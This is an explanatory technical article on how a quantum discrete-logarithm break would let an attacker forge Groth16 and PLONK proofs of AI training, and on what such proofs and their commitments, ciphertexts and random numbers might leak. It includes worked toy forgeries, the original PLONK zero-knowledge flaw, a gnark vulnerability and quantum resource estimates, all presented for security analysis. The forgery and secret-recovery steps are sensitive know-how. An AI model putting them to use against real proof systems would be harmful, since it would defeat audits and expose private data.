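If f(X) = X² + 60 modulo 101 and τ = 9, then f(9) = 141 ≡ 40, so the commitment is 40G. The true value at z = 2 is 64, and the quotient is X + 2, as in the earlier example. An honest prover therefore sends τG + 2G, whose hidden number is W = 9 + 2 = 11. The check passes because 40 − 64 = −24 and 11·(9 − 2) = 77 are equal modulo 101.

Now suppose that the prover wants to claim the value 77 instead. Dividing X² + 60 − 77 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of −13. The prover would have to include −13/(τ − 2) in W, and no combination of τG, τ²G and the other published points that an honest prover could work out from polynomials produces it. A prover who knows τ can do the division with numbers instead:

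W = (f(τ) − y)/(τ − z) = (40 − 77)/(9 − 2) = −37/7.

Modulo 101, −37 is 64 and dividing by 7 means multiplying by 29, so W = 64·29 = 1,856, which reduces to 38. The verifier accepts the false opening because 38·7 = 266 reduces to 64, which is also the value of 40 − 77 modulo 101.

The forger subtracts yG from the commitment F and multiplies the result by 1/(τ − z). This doesn't require knowing f, so F can be a commitment that somebody else made or a random point.

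A PLONK verifier checks the computation's equations only through the values that the prover claims at the challenge point. PLONK is sound because those values must come from polynomials that the prover fixed before learning the challenge. A forger who knows τ can instead commit to arbitrary polynomials, hash the messages to get the challenge, choose any values that satisfy the verifier's equations, and compute openings to match.

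### One computation, any number of forgeries

Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack. The attacker uses a quantum computer to compute τ, a number that fits in 32 bytes, from two public points, G and τG. Every later forgery needs only an ordinary computer. To forge digital signatures, by contrast, an attacker needs a new discrete logarithm for every key.

The attacker can also check the answer by multiplying G by it and comparing the result with the published point, so a quantum computer that often fails is good enough if its owner can run it again. The computer can also be slow, because the parameters of a proof system may stay the same for years, whereas a thief intercepting a Bitcoin payment has only minutes to find the key. The forger doesn't need to own the computer, because whoever recovers τ can sell it or post it online.

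Precautions during setup don't prevent this attack. One honest contributor is normally enough to keep the trapdoor τ unknown, but a discrete-logarithm break recovers it directly from the final points. *Private, Outsourced Client Input Validation for Web Services Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a setup where a trusted party generates the parameters, so nobody has to worry about what happens to τ. A regulator could do the same for training proofs, which would deal with leaks and dishonest contributors. But the regulator would still have to publish τG for the company to make its proofs, and an attacker could compute τ from that.

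One PLONK setup serves many computations, so one discrete logarithm lets the attacker forge proofs about any of them, for every developer who uses those parameters. In Groth16, the setup generates a separate δ for each set of equations. An attacker who recovers δ for one training procedure can forge proofs about that procedure for every developer who uses its parameters, but has to run the quantum computer again to attack another procedure. PostQuantum's *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports a similar conclusion from Zcash's developers, who found that one logarithm on the BLS12-381 curve would be enough to attack both of Zcash's oldest private pools.

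A regulator could keep replacing the parameters before a quantum computer can break them. This might work for a while if each break takes weeks, but it would fail if a break takes minutes.

### What the quantum computation would cost

Babbush and colleagues describe an 18-minute attack with 1,450 error-corrected, or logical, qubits and a 23-minute attack with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. They assume that the gates run one after another and take 15 microseconds each, with most of that time spent waiting for the control electronics to react to a measurement. They also assume that the hardware makes about one error per thousand operations. Machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than the superconducting chips in this estimate.

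All these figures are for secp256k1, but Groth16 and PLONK usually run on BN254 (also called alt_bn128) or BLS12-381. Babbush and colleagues did not work out attacks on these curves in detail, but they expect breaking BN254 to take only moderately more resources. BLS12-381 may require a somewhat larger machine, because its 381-bit coordinates make some of the quantum registers 50% larger. Babbush and colleagues still expect the first quantum computers that can break secp256k1-sized curves to be able to break BLS12-381.

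Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, makes the BN254 figure more concrete. The prime behind secp256k1 is very close to a power of 2, which makes its arithmetic unusually efficient, but BN254's prime has no such form. Schrottenloher's circuits for an arbitrary 256-bit prime use 84 million Toffoli gates and about 1,460 logical qubits. That is about 45% more gates than the 58 million needed for secp256k1, with the same number of qubits.

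By a similar rough estimate, an attack on BLS12-381 would need around 1,700 logical qubits, at the 4.5 qubits per bit that Babbush and colleagues report, and a little over twice as many gates as an attack on a 256-bit curve with an ordinary prime. The number of point additions depends on the size of the group, which is about 2^255, nearly the same as for secp256k1. The number of gates per addition grows with the square of the coordinate length, and (381/256)² is about 2.2.

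The quantum resources needed to break secp256k1 fell quickly during 2026. Schrottenloher published his circuits in full about two months after Babbush and colleagues had withheld theirs. Gidney, who had helped design the withheld circuits, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that anyone could have worked out the key ideas from his team's earlier papers.

More than a hundred people and their AI agents then took part in an open contest to improve the point addition, the step that dominates the attack. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July they had cut the product of qubits and gates by 86% from the contest's starting circuit. The winning circuit assumes that one of the two points is an ordinary known value, which is not true in the actual attack. A version without this assumption is still about a third below the figure of Babbush and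 colleagues, although the two teams count resources slightly differently.

Other designs reduce one resource by using more of another. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) uses 835 logical qubits but needs about two billion gates. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, start from Schrottenloher's circuits and plan the whole attack for a trapped-ion machine. The attack would use only 19,397 physical qubits and take 25.7 days, with an estimated 63% chance of success. Allowing for repeated attempts, it would take about six weeks on average.

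In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) split the attack into many shorter runs. Shorter runs are easier for an imperfect quantum computer because it has to keep errors out throughout each run. They prove that, under their limits on total work, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of less than two. With better circuits they reach a factor of nearly four, but the total work is almost nine times the baseline. Part of the saving comes from six symmetries of secp256k1. BN254 and BLS12-381 have the same symmetries because their equations also have the form y² = x³ + b, so this trick should carry over to them, unlike the one based on the special prime.

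| Design | Curve | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | secp256k1 | 1,200 | 90 million | 1 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | secp256k1 | 1,450 | 70 million | 1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | secp256k1 | about 1,460 | 58 million | 1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | any 256-bit prime | about 1,460 | 84 million | 1 |
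| Häner and colleagues | secp256k1 | 1,457 | 39 million | 1 |
| Guang and colleagues | secp256k1 | 1,246 | 12 million | 102 |

### What hardware has not yet shown

No existing machine can run any of these designs. IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint* (2026) says this about the trapped-ion plan, which IonQ's own researchers developed, and adds that the plan fits the size of the systems the company intends to build around 2028. IonQ sells both quantum computers and protection against them, so it has reasons to make that date sound close. It presented new prototypes in September 2026 but had not disclosed their error rates or any results with logical qubits, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Uses Investor Day to Detail Superion Roadmap*.

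Achieving a low enough error rate is the harder part. The design of Häner and colleagues runs 39 million gates on 1,457 logical qubits, which gives about 57 billion opportunities for a logical error, and a single error can spoil the answer. The error rate per opportunity therefore has to be well below one in 57 billion. The design of Guang and colleagues has shorter runs, which raises this limit to about one in 15 billion. PostQuantum cites a demonstration by the company QuEra of up to 96 logical qubits on a machine with 448 atoms. Those qubits used a code of distance 4, which can correct only one error at a time, whereas an attack needs much stronger protection over tens of millions of gates.

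Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes a proposal from the company Oratomic for breaking a 256-bit curve with 10,000 neutral atoms in three years, or with 26,000 in ten days. Three years is too slow to intercept a payment but could be fast enough to recover τ from parameters that stay in use for a decade. Researchers have assembled an atom array large enough that 10,000 atoms seems achievable soon, but they had not used it for computation when the article appeared.

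Forecasts vary accordingly. Long and colleagues cite one that, under explicit assumptions about hardware, puts the first attack on a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033. Gidney thinks the probability of a code-breaking machine within years is above 10% but not above 50%. He writes that a 10% chance is enough for people who work in security to act on.

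## Why past Groth16 and PLONK proofs still hide the weights and data

Suppose the hospital company publishes a Groth16 proof today, and years later somebody attacks it with a quantum computer. The attacker computes all five secret numbers of the setup from the public parameters, and then the discrete logarithms of the proof's three points, A, B and C. The attacker can then forge new proofs, but the old one still reveals nothing about the weights or the patient records, because the company mixed two random numbers into it and then deleted them.

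### How two random numbers hide a whole model

The prover in Groth's system picks the two numbers, r and s, afresh for every proof, and each is equally likely to be any element of the field. The numbers behind the first two points are then

A = α + u + rδ and B = β + v + sδ,

where u and v are sums that the prover computes from the statement and the witness. Publishing u itself would give away something about the weights. But δ is not zero, so as r ranges over the field, rδ takes every value exactly once. A is therefore equally likely to be any number, whatever u is. The same is true of B, and knowing A doesn't help to predict B, because r and s are independent. C adds nothing, since only one value of C passes the verifier's check for a given A, B and statement.

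A model with a single weight shows this in numbers. Suppose the company claims to know a secret weight w and a secret input x whose product is 12. The witness could be w = 3 and x = 4, or w = 2 and x = 6. With only one equation, Groth's formulas reduce to u = w and v = x, and the statement's term γI is 12. The prover computes C as (βw + αx)/δ + sA + rB − rsδ. With the toy trapdoor from before (α = 5, β = 7, δ = 11, modulo 101), both witnesses can lead to the same proof:

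| | w = 3, x = 4 | w = 2, x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | r = 2, s = 5 | r = 48, s = 14 |
| A = 5 + w + 11r | 30 | 30 |
| B = 7 + x + 11s | 66 | 66 |
| C | 38 | 38 |

An attacker who knows the whole trapdoor and sees 30, 66 and 38 cannot tell which column they came from. Modulo 101, 100 pairs of numbers have a product of 12. For each pair, exactly one choice of r and s produces this proof. The prover has 101² = 10,201 equally likely choices of r and s, so this proof has a probability of 1 in 10,201 whichever pair the prover used.

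Without the random numbers, A would be 5 + 3 = 8, and the attacker would subtract α and read off the weight.

Two random numbers are enough to hide a model with billions of weights, because the proof contains only two numbers that the statement doesn't already determine. Publishing thousands of proofs, such as one for each training step, doesn't help the attacker. Each proof uses its own r and s, chosen independently of the others.

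Groth's theorem already covers an attacker with a quantum computer, because zero-knowledge, as he defines it, must hold even against an attacker who has the trapdoor and unlimited time.

### Why the forger's method is also the proof of secrecy

An attacker with the trapdoor forges a proof by picking A and B at random and solving for C, which is also how Groth's simulator works. In the toy example, this produces the proof (30, 66, 38) with probability 1 in 10,201, the same as for an honest prover. The attacker can therefore make files statistically identical to the company's real proofs without having seen the model, so the real proofs give the attacker no information about the weights that it didn't already have.

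The ability to forge proofs isn't enough for this argument, which works only if the forgeries follow exactly the same distribution as honest proofs. The shortcut forgery described earlier, with A = α and B = β, shows nothing about what honest proofs reveal, because an honest prover would almost never produce it. In the first version of PLONK, anyone who knew τ could forge proofs, yet honest proofs still leaked information.

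A designer cannot keep Groth16's secrecy and get rid of its trapdoor, because the trapdoor is a consequence of zero-knowledge. In *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016) studied what happens when somebody generates the public parameters maliciously. As *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs* recounts, they proved that a system cannot combine zero-knowledge with soundness against whoever makes the parameters. A dishonest setup maker can use the trapdoor to run the simulator that zero-knowledge requires, and so prove false statements.

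### One random coefficient for each visible value

PLONK proofs reveal more numbers than Groth16 proofs, so they need more randomness. The prover stores the secret values of the computation in polynomials. A computation with n operations uses n special points. For example, the polynomial for the left-hand inputs equals the first operation's left-hand input at the first point, the second operation's at the second point, and so on. To hide these values, the prover adds a random polynomial multiplied by Z(X), a public polynomial that is zero at all n points. This leaves the stored values unchanged but makes the polynomial's values everywhere else random.

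Take a single operation, whose special point is X = 1, so that Z(X) = X − 1. The secret weight is again 3. Suppose the prover used only one random coefficient, 5:

f(X) = 3 + 5(X − 1).

The proof contains, in the clear, the value of f at the verifier's challenge point, along with the commitment f(τ)G. Suppose the challenge is 2, the value there is 8, and τ = 9. A quantum computer can find from the commitment that f(τ) is 43. The straight line through (2, 8) and (9, 43) has the value 3 at X = 1, so the attacker learns that the weight is 3. An attacker without a quantum computer could not do this directly, but could guess the weight, compute the matching coefficient from the value 8, and check the guess against the commitment.

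With two random coefficients, 5 and 8, the polynomial becomes

f(X) = 3 + (5X + 8)(X − 1).

Modulo 101, the attacker now sees f(2) = 21 and f(9) = 23. These two values no longer determine the curve. For instance, 2 + (68X + 85)(X − 1) passes through the same two points and stores a weight of 2. For every possible weight, exactly one pair of coefficients fits both values.

*How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* (Sefranek, 2024) proves the general rule. With k random coefficients, the polynomial's values at any k distinct points outside the n special ones are uniformly random and independent. The designer therefore has to count every value that an attacker with unlimited computing power could see, including the value at τ hidden in the commitment. The count for PLONK is below, where z is the challenge and multiplying each special point by ω gives the next.

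| Polynomial | Points where its value is exposed | Random coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand inputs | τ, z | 2 |
| Right-hand inputs | τ, z | 2 |
| Outputs | τ, z | 2 |
| Wiring check | τ, ωz, ωτ | 3 |

The wiring polynomial is a running product used to check that each output reaches the right inputs. The check compares the polynomial's value at each point x with its value at the next point, ωx. The proof doesn't include the value at ωτ, but an attacker can work it out from the commitment to another polynomial, called the quotient.

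### The flaw in the original PLONK

The prover divides the computation's combined equations by Z(X) to get a polynomial called the quotient. The division leaves no remainder only if the equations hold at all n points. The quotient can have degree up to 3n + 5, about three times that of the other polynomials. Committing to it whole would require a setup with about three times as many points, so the prover splits it into three pieces and commits to each separately.

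Gabizon and colleagues had argued only informally that PLONK was zero-knowledge. When Sefranek tried to build a simulator, it could calculate the value of the whole quotient at τ from the other values, but it could not produce the quotient's three pieces. In a field of p elements, p² different triples of pieces add up to the right total, and a real proof contains a particular one that depends on the witness. The nine random coefficients in the original specification masked the whole quotient but not the separate pieces.

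Sefranek's attack on the old version is easiest to see for a single multiplication. Let the left-hand input be 3, hidden by 5X + 8 as above, and the right-hand input be 4, hidden by 6X + 2. In a computation this small, the second piece of the quotient is simply the product of the two leading random coefficients, 5·6 = 30. The attacker suspects that the inputs were either 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and tests both guesses:

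- If the inputs were 3 and 4, the exposed values of the two polynomials imply leading coefficients of 5 and 6. Their product is 30, which matches.
- If the inputs were 2 and 6, the same values imply leading coefficients of 68 and 82. Their product is 21 modulo 101, which doesn't match.

So the inputs were 3 and 4. Sefranek describes how the attack extends to larger computations, where the attacker recovers all nine coefficients for each guess and checks which guess gives the right pieces.

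Sefranek and PLONK's designers fixed the problem in the version of the specification dated June 29, 2022. The prover now picks two more random numbers. It multiplies one by a power of X and adds the result to the first piece, then subtracts the number itself from the second piece, which leaves the total unchanged. It uses the other number in the same way on the second and third pieces. The values of the second and third pieces at τ are then uniformly random, and the total determines the value of the first, much as the verifier's equation determines C in Groth16.

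Sefranek proved that the patched version has statistical zero-knowledge, with real and simulated proofs differing by at most (5n + 2)/p. Part of this error comes from the chance that τ or the challenge is one of the n special points where Z is zero, so the random coefficients have no effect. Another part comes from the chance of a division by zero, which would force the prover to abort. With n = 2^28 operations and a field of about 2^255 elements, the bound is about 2^−225.

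### What unpatched proofs give away

A discrete-logarithm break makes the old flaw much worse. Sefranek's attacker has to recover the numbers behind the commitments, which nobody can do today. He leaves open whether the old proofs leak anything to an attacker who cannot compute discrete logarithms.

Testing guesses about an old proof also takes a quantum attacker longer than forgery. One logarithm, τ, is enough to forge any number of proofs. To test guesses, the attacker needs τ and seven more logarithms for each proof, one for each commitment to the four polynomials in the table and the three pieces of the quotient. At 18 minutes per logarithm, the figure Babbush and colleagues gave for Bitcoin's curve, those seven would take about two hours. At six weeks each, the average for the trapped-ion design, they would take almost ten months. Both times would be longer for pairing curves.

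Even then, the attacker can't read out the model. The three pieces contain only two numbers beyond the total, so an unpatched proof can leak at most about 64 bytes about the witness. This is far too little to reconstruct billions of weights, but enough to confirm a guess. The attacker has to guess every value in the computation to predict the pieces, and a stranger would have no chance of doing that for a whole training run. But a former employee with the starting weights, the training code and nearly all the data could repeat the run with and without a certain patient's record, and find out which version the proof came from.

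The type of commitment also affects this attack. If the proof refers to a Pedersen commitment to the dataset, the witness includes the commitment's random number, but an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can calculate the number that fits each guess. If the company used a hash commitment with 256 random bits mixed in, the attacker would also have to guess those bits, which is infeasible even with Grover's algorithm.

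A company that has published PLONK proofs should therefore find out which version its software followed. A date after June 2022 isn't enough to tell, because developers may have adopted the fix late or changed the design. For example, o1Labs' *A More Efficient Approach to Zero Knowledge for PLONK* concerns a variant with a different commitment scheme, which requires padding polynomials to a power-of-two length. Several of PLONK's polynomials already have such a length, and the usual random terms would push them just over it, so o1Labs hides them in another way. Sefranek's theorem doesn't automatically apply to such variants, so each needs its own count of exposed values.

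### Does a quantum attacker see through the hash function?

PLONK derives its challenges by hashing, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Simulators for such proofs often choose the challenge first and then change the hash function's output to match it. This step needs a separate analysis against quantum attackers, because they can evaluate the hash function on a superposition of all its inputs and might detect the change.

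In *On Quantum Simulation-Soundness*, Abdolmaleki, Chevalier and colleagues consider an even stronger attacker, who can query the simulator itself in superposition, and ask whether this helps the attacker prove false statements. They construct systems that are secure against quantum computers making ordinary queries but not against superposition queries, so the first kind of security doesn't imply the second. They also prove that the Fiat–Shamir transformation can be made secure against superposition queries.

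This concern doesn't apply to Groth16, because its prover and verifier exchange no challenges. It barely applies to PLONK, because Sefranek's simulator knows τ and can compute each challenge by hashing, as an honest prover does, without changing the hash function. Real and simulated proofs would therefore look alike even to someone who had the complete table of the hash function's outputs, which is more than any quantum query could reveal. Old proofs are also ordinary files whose provers finished years ago, so an attacker cannot send those provers quantum queries.

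### What if the setup was malicious?

The argument so far assumes an honest setup. If the regulator generates the parameters, as in the arrangement discussed earlier, it might choose them so that it can extract the company's secrets. A state that accepts parameters from a rival faces the same risk.

*Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (Fuchsbauer, 2018) describes a deployed Bitcoin protocol for selling information, such as the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. The buyer generates the parameters for Pinocchio, an older pairing-based proof system, and the seller uses it to prove that the solution is correct before getting paid. Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo showed that a buyer could rig the parameters and learn something about the solution from the proof without paying.

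The toy Groth16 example shows how rigged parameters can leak a weight. To compute C, the prover multiplies w by a published point that should encode β/δ. Suppose the setup maker secretly adds 1 to the encoded number. When w is 3, C comes out as 41 instead of 38. The setup maker knows the trapdoor, so they can compute the correct C from A and B, and the difference is the weight. On a real curve the difference would be the point 3G, which the setup maker could easily recognise without a quantum computer by trying small multiples of G.

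The company would notice the problem if it checked its own proof before publishing, because the verifier rejects C = 41. It can also detect the problem in advance by using a pairing to test whether the supposed β/δ gives β when multiplied by δ. Fuchsbauer shows that the prover can check everything that matters this way using Groth16's published points, and that one check of the parameters is enough for all later proofs. Pinocchio's parameters needed four extra points to make this possible.

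If the parameters pass, Groth16 has what Bellare and colleagues call subversion zero-knowledge, meaning the proofs are zero-knowledge even if an adversary made the parameters. Fuchsbauer's proof of this requires an additional assumption, because the simulator needs the trapdoor and a malicious setup maker won't hand it over. He assumes that anyone who can produce the points G, tG and t²G must know t, so t can be extracted from the setup maker's program. Such assumptions are hard to test, but a simulator with a quantum computer wouldn't need this one, because it could calculate the trapdoor from the parameters. A quantum attacker could therefore compute anything they could learn from the proof without seeing it.

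Fuchsbauer also proves a weaker guarantee, called witness indistinguishability, that needs no assumption. Once the parameters have passed the check, proofs from two different witnesses for the same statement have exactly the same distribution, as in the table for w = 3 and w = 2. This guarantee is worthless for a Sudoku with only one solution, because there is no second witness. It is more useful for a training proof about Pedersen commitments, which have openings to every possible set of weights, because the attacker cannot tell the real weights from any others that satisfy the statement.

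Fuchsbauer's paper is older than PLONK, and Sefranek's theorem assumes that the setup chose τ at random, so neither covers a malicious PLONK setup. Such a setup could choose τ to be one of the n special points. The random terms would vanish there, and each commitment would encode a raw value from the witness. In the one-operation example, τ = 1 would turn the commitment to f into 3G. The company can rule this out with little computation. It checks that the published point for τ^n is not G, since every special point gives 1 when raised to the power n, and uses pairings to confirm that the other points encode successive powers of τ. For any other τ, Sefranek's calculation still holds.

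### Nothing to harvest, with conditions

Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In *Quantum computing and blockchains*, an article for a16z crypto, the computer scientist Justin Thaler argues that this threat makes it urgent to replace today's encryption but doesn't apply to zero-knowledge SNARKs, even those that use elliptic curves. He writes that "there is no confidential information to 'harvest now' for later decryption". Someone who stores the toy proof (30, 66, 38) and later breaks the curve has two random numbers and a third that follows from them.

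Thaler makes this claim about all zero-knowledge SNARKs, which is slightly too broad. It holds for systems whose zero-knowledge is perfect or statistical, such as Groth16 and the patched version of PLONK. Proofs from the unpatched version, which was also called PLONK, do contain information an attacker could harvest. In *Quantum Disruption*, Mallick, Zeldin and colleagues (2025) more carefully state that the zero-knowledge of pairing-based SNARKs is "often statistical or perfect" and in that case survives a quantum attacker.

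*SoK: Stablecoins in the Quantum Era* (Chatzigiannis, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists zero-knowledge witnesses among the secrets that an attacker could expose later from data archived now. The list also includes encrypted messages and the ring signatures that hide who sent a payment, both of which a quantum computer can unmask. The warning about witnesses is justified for proofs whose zero-knowledge is only computational, but it is wrong for Groth16. The same paper notes that Pedersen commitments still hide their values after a break and that privacy has to be assessed separately for each construction.

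Thaler makes an exception for blockchains that publish encrypted payment details, which anyone can record. The same exception applies to a company that publishes a Groth16 proof together with training data encrypted under an elliptic-curve key, because an attacker who breaks the curve can decrypt the data without using the proof.

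## What can leak around a proof that hides everything

A company that files a proof of training usually files other items with it, such as commitments, encrypted logs and test scores, but the zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof. A simulator that has never seen the weights can produce a convincing proof, but it can't produce an encrypted copy of the weights or a hash of them. An attacker can therefore ignore the proof and study the other items. Some of these leak secrets today, and others would leak them only once an attacker can compute the discrete logarithms that protect them.

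### Encrypted channels and attachments

Suppose an inspector asks for the training logs and the company sends them over an encrypted connection. The two sides first have to agree on a key, often by elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. On the toy curve, the company picks a secret number, say 3, and sends 3G = (10, 6). The inspector picks 5 and sends 5G = (9, 16). Each side multiplies the other's point by its own number, and both get 15G = (3, 16), which they turn into the key. An eavesdropper who stored the two points and later recovers the 3 can do the same multiplication and decrypt the logs. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

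Encrypted attachments are riskier than encrypted connections. A regulator might require each company to attach its training data, encrypted to the regulator's public key kG, so that inspectors can open it during an investigation. The company would also prove that the attachment contains the same data as its commitment. ElGamal is the natural choice of encryption, and its secrecy depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A well-designed connection uses new numbers for every session, so an eavesdropper has to compute a new logarithm for each one. The regulator's k stays the same, so computing one logarithm opens every attachment that any company has sent. The thief can also use the proof to confirm that the stolen data is genuine. If the filings are in a public register, the thief doesn't have to intercept anything. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* makes the same point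 about ciphertexts on a blockchain.

The remedy is encryption that doesn't rely on elliptic curves, such as ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST finalized in August 2024. In December 2026, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

News broke in the same week that larger keys strengthen the new standards less than cryptographers had thought, though the shortfall appears only at key sizes too large for practical use (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*). A cautious company can derive its key from both ML-KEM and Diffie–Hellman, so that an attacker has to break both. Adopting the new standards, with or without Diffie–Hellman, doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

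### Commitments that confirm a guess

A Pedersen commitment hides the weights only because it includes a random multiple of H. If a developer leaves that term out, the commitment is just a sum of public points, each multiplied by a weight. With G and H from the toy example as the public points and 4 and 2 as the weights, the commitment is 4G + 2H = 18G = (5, 16). Anyone who suspects these weights can check them without a quantum computer by redoing the sum and comparing. A KZG commitment without random coefficients has the same weakness, because anyone can compute f(τ)G from the published points for a guessed polynomial f.

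To test a commitment to a whole model, the attacker has to guess every weight. This is hopeless for someone who doesn't know the weights, but anyone can use the commitment to check whether a supposedly new model is an exact copy of a public one. Commitments to successive training steps reveal more, because subtracting one unblinded commitment from the next gives a commitment to the change alone. If the step altered only a few weights, the change may be easy to guess.

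gnark, a widely used library for writing Groth16 and PLONK proofs, had a flaw of this kind. It extends Groth16 so that the prover can commit to some secret values, hash the commitment, and use the result as a random challenge inside the equations. The proof then contains an extra point, D. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024), the prover computes D by multiplying each committed value by a point from the proving key and adding up the results. This sum includes no random term, and the proving key is public.

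The verifier adds D to the statement's point I, so the numbers behind the points have to satisfy

AB = αβ + γ(I + D) + δC.

A and B are still uniformly random, and the rest of the equation still determines C, so these three points reveal nothing that D doesn't. Groth's theorem still held for the three-point proof he described, but gnark's users were publishing a proof with an extra point.

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024) lists gnark versions before 0.11.0 as vulnerable and warns that an attacker may be able to find small secret values by trying every possibility. PLONK proofs made with gnark did not have this flaw. In the proposed repair, which Kodem Security describes, the prover adds a random multiple of a new point to D and subtracts a matching amount from C so that the equation still balances. Users of an old version can instead randomize the values they commit to.

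Kodem Security's description adds that trying every possibility is infeasible if the prover committed to many values, but an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms may not need to try them all. Suppose D commits to ten secret 16-bit numbers. There are 2^160 possible combinations, and even splitting the numbers into two groups of five and looking for matches takes about 2^80 steps. After a discrete-logarithm break, the attacker can use the setup trapdoor to find the logarithm of each public point, and can find the logarithm of D with one more computation. This gives a linear equation with ten small unknowns, modulo a prime of about 255 bits. The chance that a second set of 16-bit numbers also fits is around 2^−95. Lattice reduction, a standard method for finding small solutions to such equations, would recover all ten numbers in seconds on a laptop.

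The method fails for a million weights because a vast number of combinations satisfy the equation. The break then gives attackers little beyond the ability to test guesses, which they already had.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-45039* (2024) describes a separate flaw in the same extension that broke soundness. With two or more commitments, a cheating prover could fix all but one of them before choosing the values they were supposed to contain. The prover could therefore learn challenges that should have been unpredictable.

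### Hashes and random numbers

Hash commitments don't depend on discrete logarithms, but they too allow guessing if the developer omits the random bits, often called a salt. Suppose a patient record consists of a date of birth, a sex and one of 10,000 diagnosis codes. If birth dates span a century, there are about 730 million possible records. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second can try them all in just over a minute. In a Merkle tree, opening one record also reveals its neighbour's hash, so showing an inspector one patient's record can expose another's.

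A discrete-logarithm break makes no difference to this attack. Grover's search could matter only for records with too many plausible versions to enumerate on ordinary computers, and it doesn't help much there either. For a record with 2^80 plausible versions, it would need about 2^40 sequential steps. Even if each step took only a thousand gates at 15 microseconds per gate, the search would take more than 500 years.

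The random numbers in Groth16 proofs and Pedersen commitments have to be unpredictable as well. In the toy proof (30, 66, 38), whose statement was that w·x = 12, an attacker who knows the trapdoor can calculate that w = 25 − 11r and x = 59 − 11s modulo 101. This is useless if r and s can be anything. But suppose that a faulty generator can produce only four pairs:

| r, s | w | x | w·x modulo 101 |
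|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3, 9 | 93 | 61 | 17 |
| 10, 20 | 16 | 41 | 50 |
| 40, 7 | 90 | 83 | 97 |

Only the first pair fits the statement, so the secrets must be 3 and 4. A real generator that starts from a 32-bit number has about four billion possible outputs, which an attacker can search in the same way.

Even a good random number generator weakens the guarantee in theory. Software typically stretches a random seed of about 256 bits into all the random numbers it needs. The pair r and s can then take at most about 2^256 of its roughly 2^510 possible values, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. The secrecy of a real Groth16 proof therefore depends on its generator. If the generator uses hash functions or ordinary ciphers, a quantum attacker would still need about 2^128 steps to find the seed.

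Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST recommended from 2006 to 2014, is an exception because it uses elliptic curves. Anyone who finds the discrete logarithm that links its two public points can predict its later output from a short stretch of earlier output. If an attacker could compute discrete logarithms, a company that still used this generator could lose its secrets, even though its proofs were supposed to be immune.

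### Numbers in the statement itself

Zero-knowledge doesn't protect the statement itself, which can reveal a lot. Suppose a company proves that its one-weight model has a squared error of 16 on a test example with x = 2 and y = 10. Then (2w − 10)² = 16, so the weight is either 3 or 7. If the company also reports an error of 49 on x = 1 and y = 10, the weight must also be either 3 or 17, so it is 3.

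A large model has far too many weights for a few test scores to determine them, but the scores can still expose individual records. Suppose the company reports that its model's average loss (a measure of error) on 1,000 patient records is 2.000. One patient withdraws, and the company reports an average of 1.998 for the same model on the remaining 999. Anyone can now calculate the loss on the missing record:

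1,000·2.000 − 999·1.998 = 3.998.

The model's loss on a record suggests whether the model was trained on it, with an unusually low loss suggesting that it was. Quantum computers don't affect this leak. The company can reduce it by proving only that the loss is below an agreed limit, so each proof reveals one yes-or-no answer.

### Zcash's proofs, ciphertexts and commitments

Zcash has published proofs, commitments and ciphertexts together on a public ledger since 2016. It records money as "notes", each with an owner and a value. To pay someone privately, the sender publishes a commitment to a new note, an encrypted copy of the note for the recipient, and a proof that the payment doesn't create money. Sapling, one of Zcash's private pools, uses Groth16, and the newer Orchard pool uses Halo 2. Both proof systems rely on elliptic curves.

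The proposal *Orchard Quantum Recoverability* (ZIP 2005; Hopwood and Grigg, 2025) considers what a discrete-logarithm break would do to this system. Neither kind of proof would reveal anything more about the payments as long as the attacker doesn't know the addresses involved. But an attacker who knows the recipient's address could decrypt a payment's ciphertext.

The address matters because the sender uses it to make the encryption key. Each address determines two points, g and k·g, where k is the recipient's secret key for reading incoming notes. The sender picks a random number e, publishes e·g alongside the ciphertext, and derives the encryption key from e·k·g. An attacker with the address can compute k with one discrete logarithm, multiply e·g by it, and read every note sent to that address. Without the address, the attacker has only e·g and knows neither g nor k. Zcash users can keep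 their addresses private, but a regulator has to publish its key for companies to encrypt data to it, so training data in attachments wouldn't have this protection.

ZIP 2005 protects people's funds and the money supply but not their privacy. The forum post *Quantum Recoverability* explains that the proposal's original name, "Quantum Resilience", seemed too strong for this reason.

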